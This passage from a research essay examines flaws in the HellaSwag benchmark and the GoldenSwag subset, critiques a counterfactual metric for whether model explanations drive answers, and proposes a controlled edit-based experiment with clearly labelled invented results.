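| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Nonsensical context | 4.9% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Nonsensical correct ending | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| One or more nonsensical wrong endings | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending just as good as the correct one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No plausible ending | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

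Some of these rates are probably too high. Claude may have marked so many of the video items' contexts as ungrammatical because they stop in the middle of a sentence, as the dog's context does with "She". This is likelier than Chizhov and colleagues' suggestion that the original GPT wrote the contexts, since GPT wrote only the wrong endings. The 21.1% of items said to have two equally good endings is also hard to reconcile with the human score of 95.6%, because people would have had to guess between those endings and would have lost about ten points.

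The second part of the study doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. The researchers removed the context, leaving only the endings and any opening words such as "She", and asked the models to choose again. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same. The table shows the results for two 32-billion-parameter models that were given all four endings together.

| | Qwen 2.5 32B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
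| Correct with context | 92% | 86% |
| Correct without context | 70% | 50% |
| Correct both times | 67% | 45% |
| Same choice both times, right or wrong | 70% | 50% |

Without the context, both models still do far better than the 25% expected from guessing. But a model that can choose an ending without the context may still use the context when it has it, so Chizhov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the context isn't decisive in about 68% of cases. Even a model that guessed at random without the context would pick the same ending as it did with the context a quarter of the time.

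These results do mean that some endings have an advantage because of how they read, regardless of the context, and editing the context doesn't remove this advantage. In the version of the dog item where the dog is dripping wet after a bath, A becomes the best ending, but it still has its grammatical slip, and C is still the one that a person wrote. A model could take full account of the wet dog and still choose C because it reads better. The same is true throughout HellaSwag. People wrote the correct endings and GPT wrote the wrong ones, so any edit that makes a different ending correct also moves the correct answer from human text to machine text.

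Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a subset of 1,525 items, about 15% of the validation set. They removed items with ungrammatical text, a context or correct ending that made no sense, alternative endings as good as the correct one, or endings of very different lengths. They also removed any item that at least seven of their ten models answered correctly without the context.

On GoldenSwag, the small models score below chance without the context. The last filter partly guarantees this by removing the items on which they did well, but GoldenSwag is still a better starting point than the full HellaSwag dataset. It doesn't solve the problem of unneeded explanations, because the larger models, without writing an explanation, score even higher on it than on HellaSwag.

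### What a single score can hide

These uncertainties affect the pilot's main result, a COS of 12.1% without CSR and 37.5% with it. Let v be the share of edits that are valid, s the flip rate on those edits, and f the flip rate on the rest, which include edits that leave the right ending unchanged and edits that leave no clear right ending. Then

COS = v · s + (1 − v) · f

The pilot reports the left-hand side of this equation and nothing on the right. For illustration, let v be 0.524, the share that Akter and colleagues give for operators that matter in open narrative. If f is 10%, the score with CSR gives

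0.375 = 0.524 · s + 0.476 · 0.10

so s is about 62%. Other values of f give quite different results.

| Flip rate on the other edits (f) | Flip rate on valid edits (s) without CSR | Flip rate on valid edits (s) with CSR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 72% |
| 10% | 14% | 62% |
| 20% | 5% | 53% |
| The same as s | 12.1% | 37.5% |

In the top row, the model with CSR changes its answer after 72% of the valid edits and never after invalid ones, which would be impressive. In the bottom row, it changes its answer just as often whether or not the edit was valid, so the changes aren't evidence that it follows the meaning. We can't tell from one reported score which row is closer to the truth.

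The gain of 25 points is just as hard to interpret, because CSR rewards a model for reacting to edits and so could easily have raised f as well as s. If f rose from 0% to 40%, then s rose only from 23% to 35%, and about three-quarters of the additional flips came from invalid edits. We also don't know v for the pilot's antonyms. If only 30% of the edits were valid, the model with CSR must have flipped on at least 11% of the others, because flipping on every valid edit would give a COS of only 30%.

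Having people label each edit as valid or invalid would be enough to measure s and f separately. But s would still include flips caused by the change in wording and flips to an ending that the edited text doesn't support.

### A design that could separate the cases

A better test would vary one sentence of the explanation and keep everything else the same. For example, an invented item could have the context "A man stands in his driveway with two bags of groceries. He". Ending A is "carries them into the kitchen", ending B is "puts them in the car", and the other two are clearly wrong. The context fits both A and B, so the choice between them has to come from the explanation.

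| Condition | What the explanation says | Best ending |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The groceries are for dinner at his own house." | A |
| Valid edit | "The groceries are for dinner at his mother's house." | B |
| Matched paraphrase | "The groceries are for dinner at his own home." | A |
| Irrelevant edit | "The groceries are for lunch at his own house." | A |
| No explanation | Nothing | A or B |
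| No context or explanation | Nothing, and the model sees only the endings | None |

Each of the three edits replaces a single word. The paraphrase measures the effect of new wording, and the irrelevant edit measures the effect of a change in meaning that shouldn't affect the answer. None of the sentences mentions a kitchen or a car, so the model can't find the answer by matching words.

The experiment would then go as follows.

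1. Several people read the context, one version of the explanation and the four endings, without knowing the intended answer, and choose an ending. The experimenter keeps only the items on which nearly everyone agrees.
2. For half of the items, the original explanation supports B and the valid edit supports A. If a model prefers the wording of one ending, this preference then works in favor of the edit as often as against it.
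3. The model answers immediately after the explanation, and the experimenter records the probability of each ending. If the developer doesn't provide probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them.
4. For each item, the experimenter subtracts the probability of the newly supported ending after the paraphrase from its probability after the valid edit. A paired test checks whether the average difference is above zero. The same calculation with the irrelevant edit in place of the paraphrase checks whether the model is reacting to any change of meaning.

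This test is more demanding than a COS because it checks for a particular new ending. This is also an advantage over the medical experiments, in which swapping the gender did not create a new right answer.

The invented results below show how the conditions work together. The first three columns give the share of answers that switch to the ending the valid edit supports. The fourth gives the share of items on which the model picks the original ending with no explanation.

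| Valid edit | Paraphrase | Irrelevant edit | Original ending, no explanation | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 6% | 55% | The model uses the reason |
| 30% | 28% | 31% | 55% | Any new wording can change the answer |
| 30% | 5% | 29% | 55% | Any new meaning can change the answer |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 97% | The model doesn't need the explanation |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 55% | The explanation affects the answer, but not through this reason |

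The valid edit alone would not distinguish the second model from the third, or the fourth from the fifth. The fifth model often picks a different ending without its explanations, so they clearly affect its answers, but changing the stated reason has almost no effect. The model might be using another sentence, or the additional text might help it regardless of content. Replacing the explanation with filler of the same length would help to distinguish these possibilities.

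Such an experiment could be fairly small. If valid edits flip 20% of the answers and paraphrases flip 10%, a standard paired test on about 200 items has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the two kinds of flip are independent. Most of the work would go into writing items that people agree on.

The main drawback of these items is that their contexts deliberately leave the answer open, while most HellaSwag contexts are meant to settle it. A model might rely on its explanation only when the context doesn't settle the answer. The experimenter should therefore also include ordinary HellaSwag items and report them separately, even though many unchanged answers on those items will be hard to interpret.
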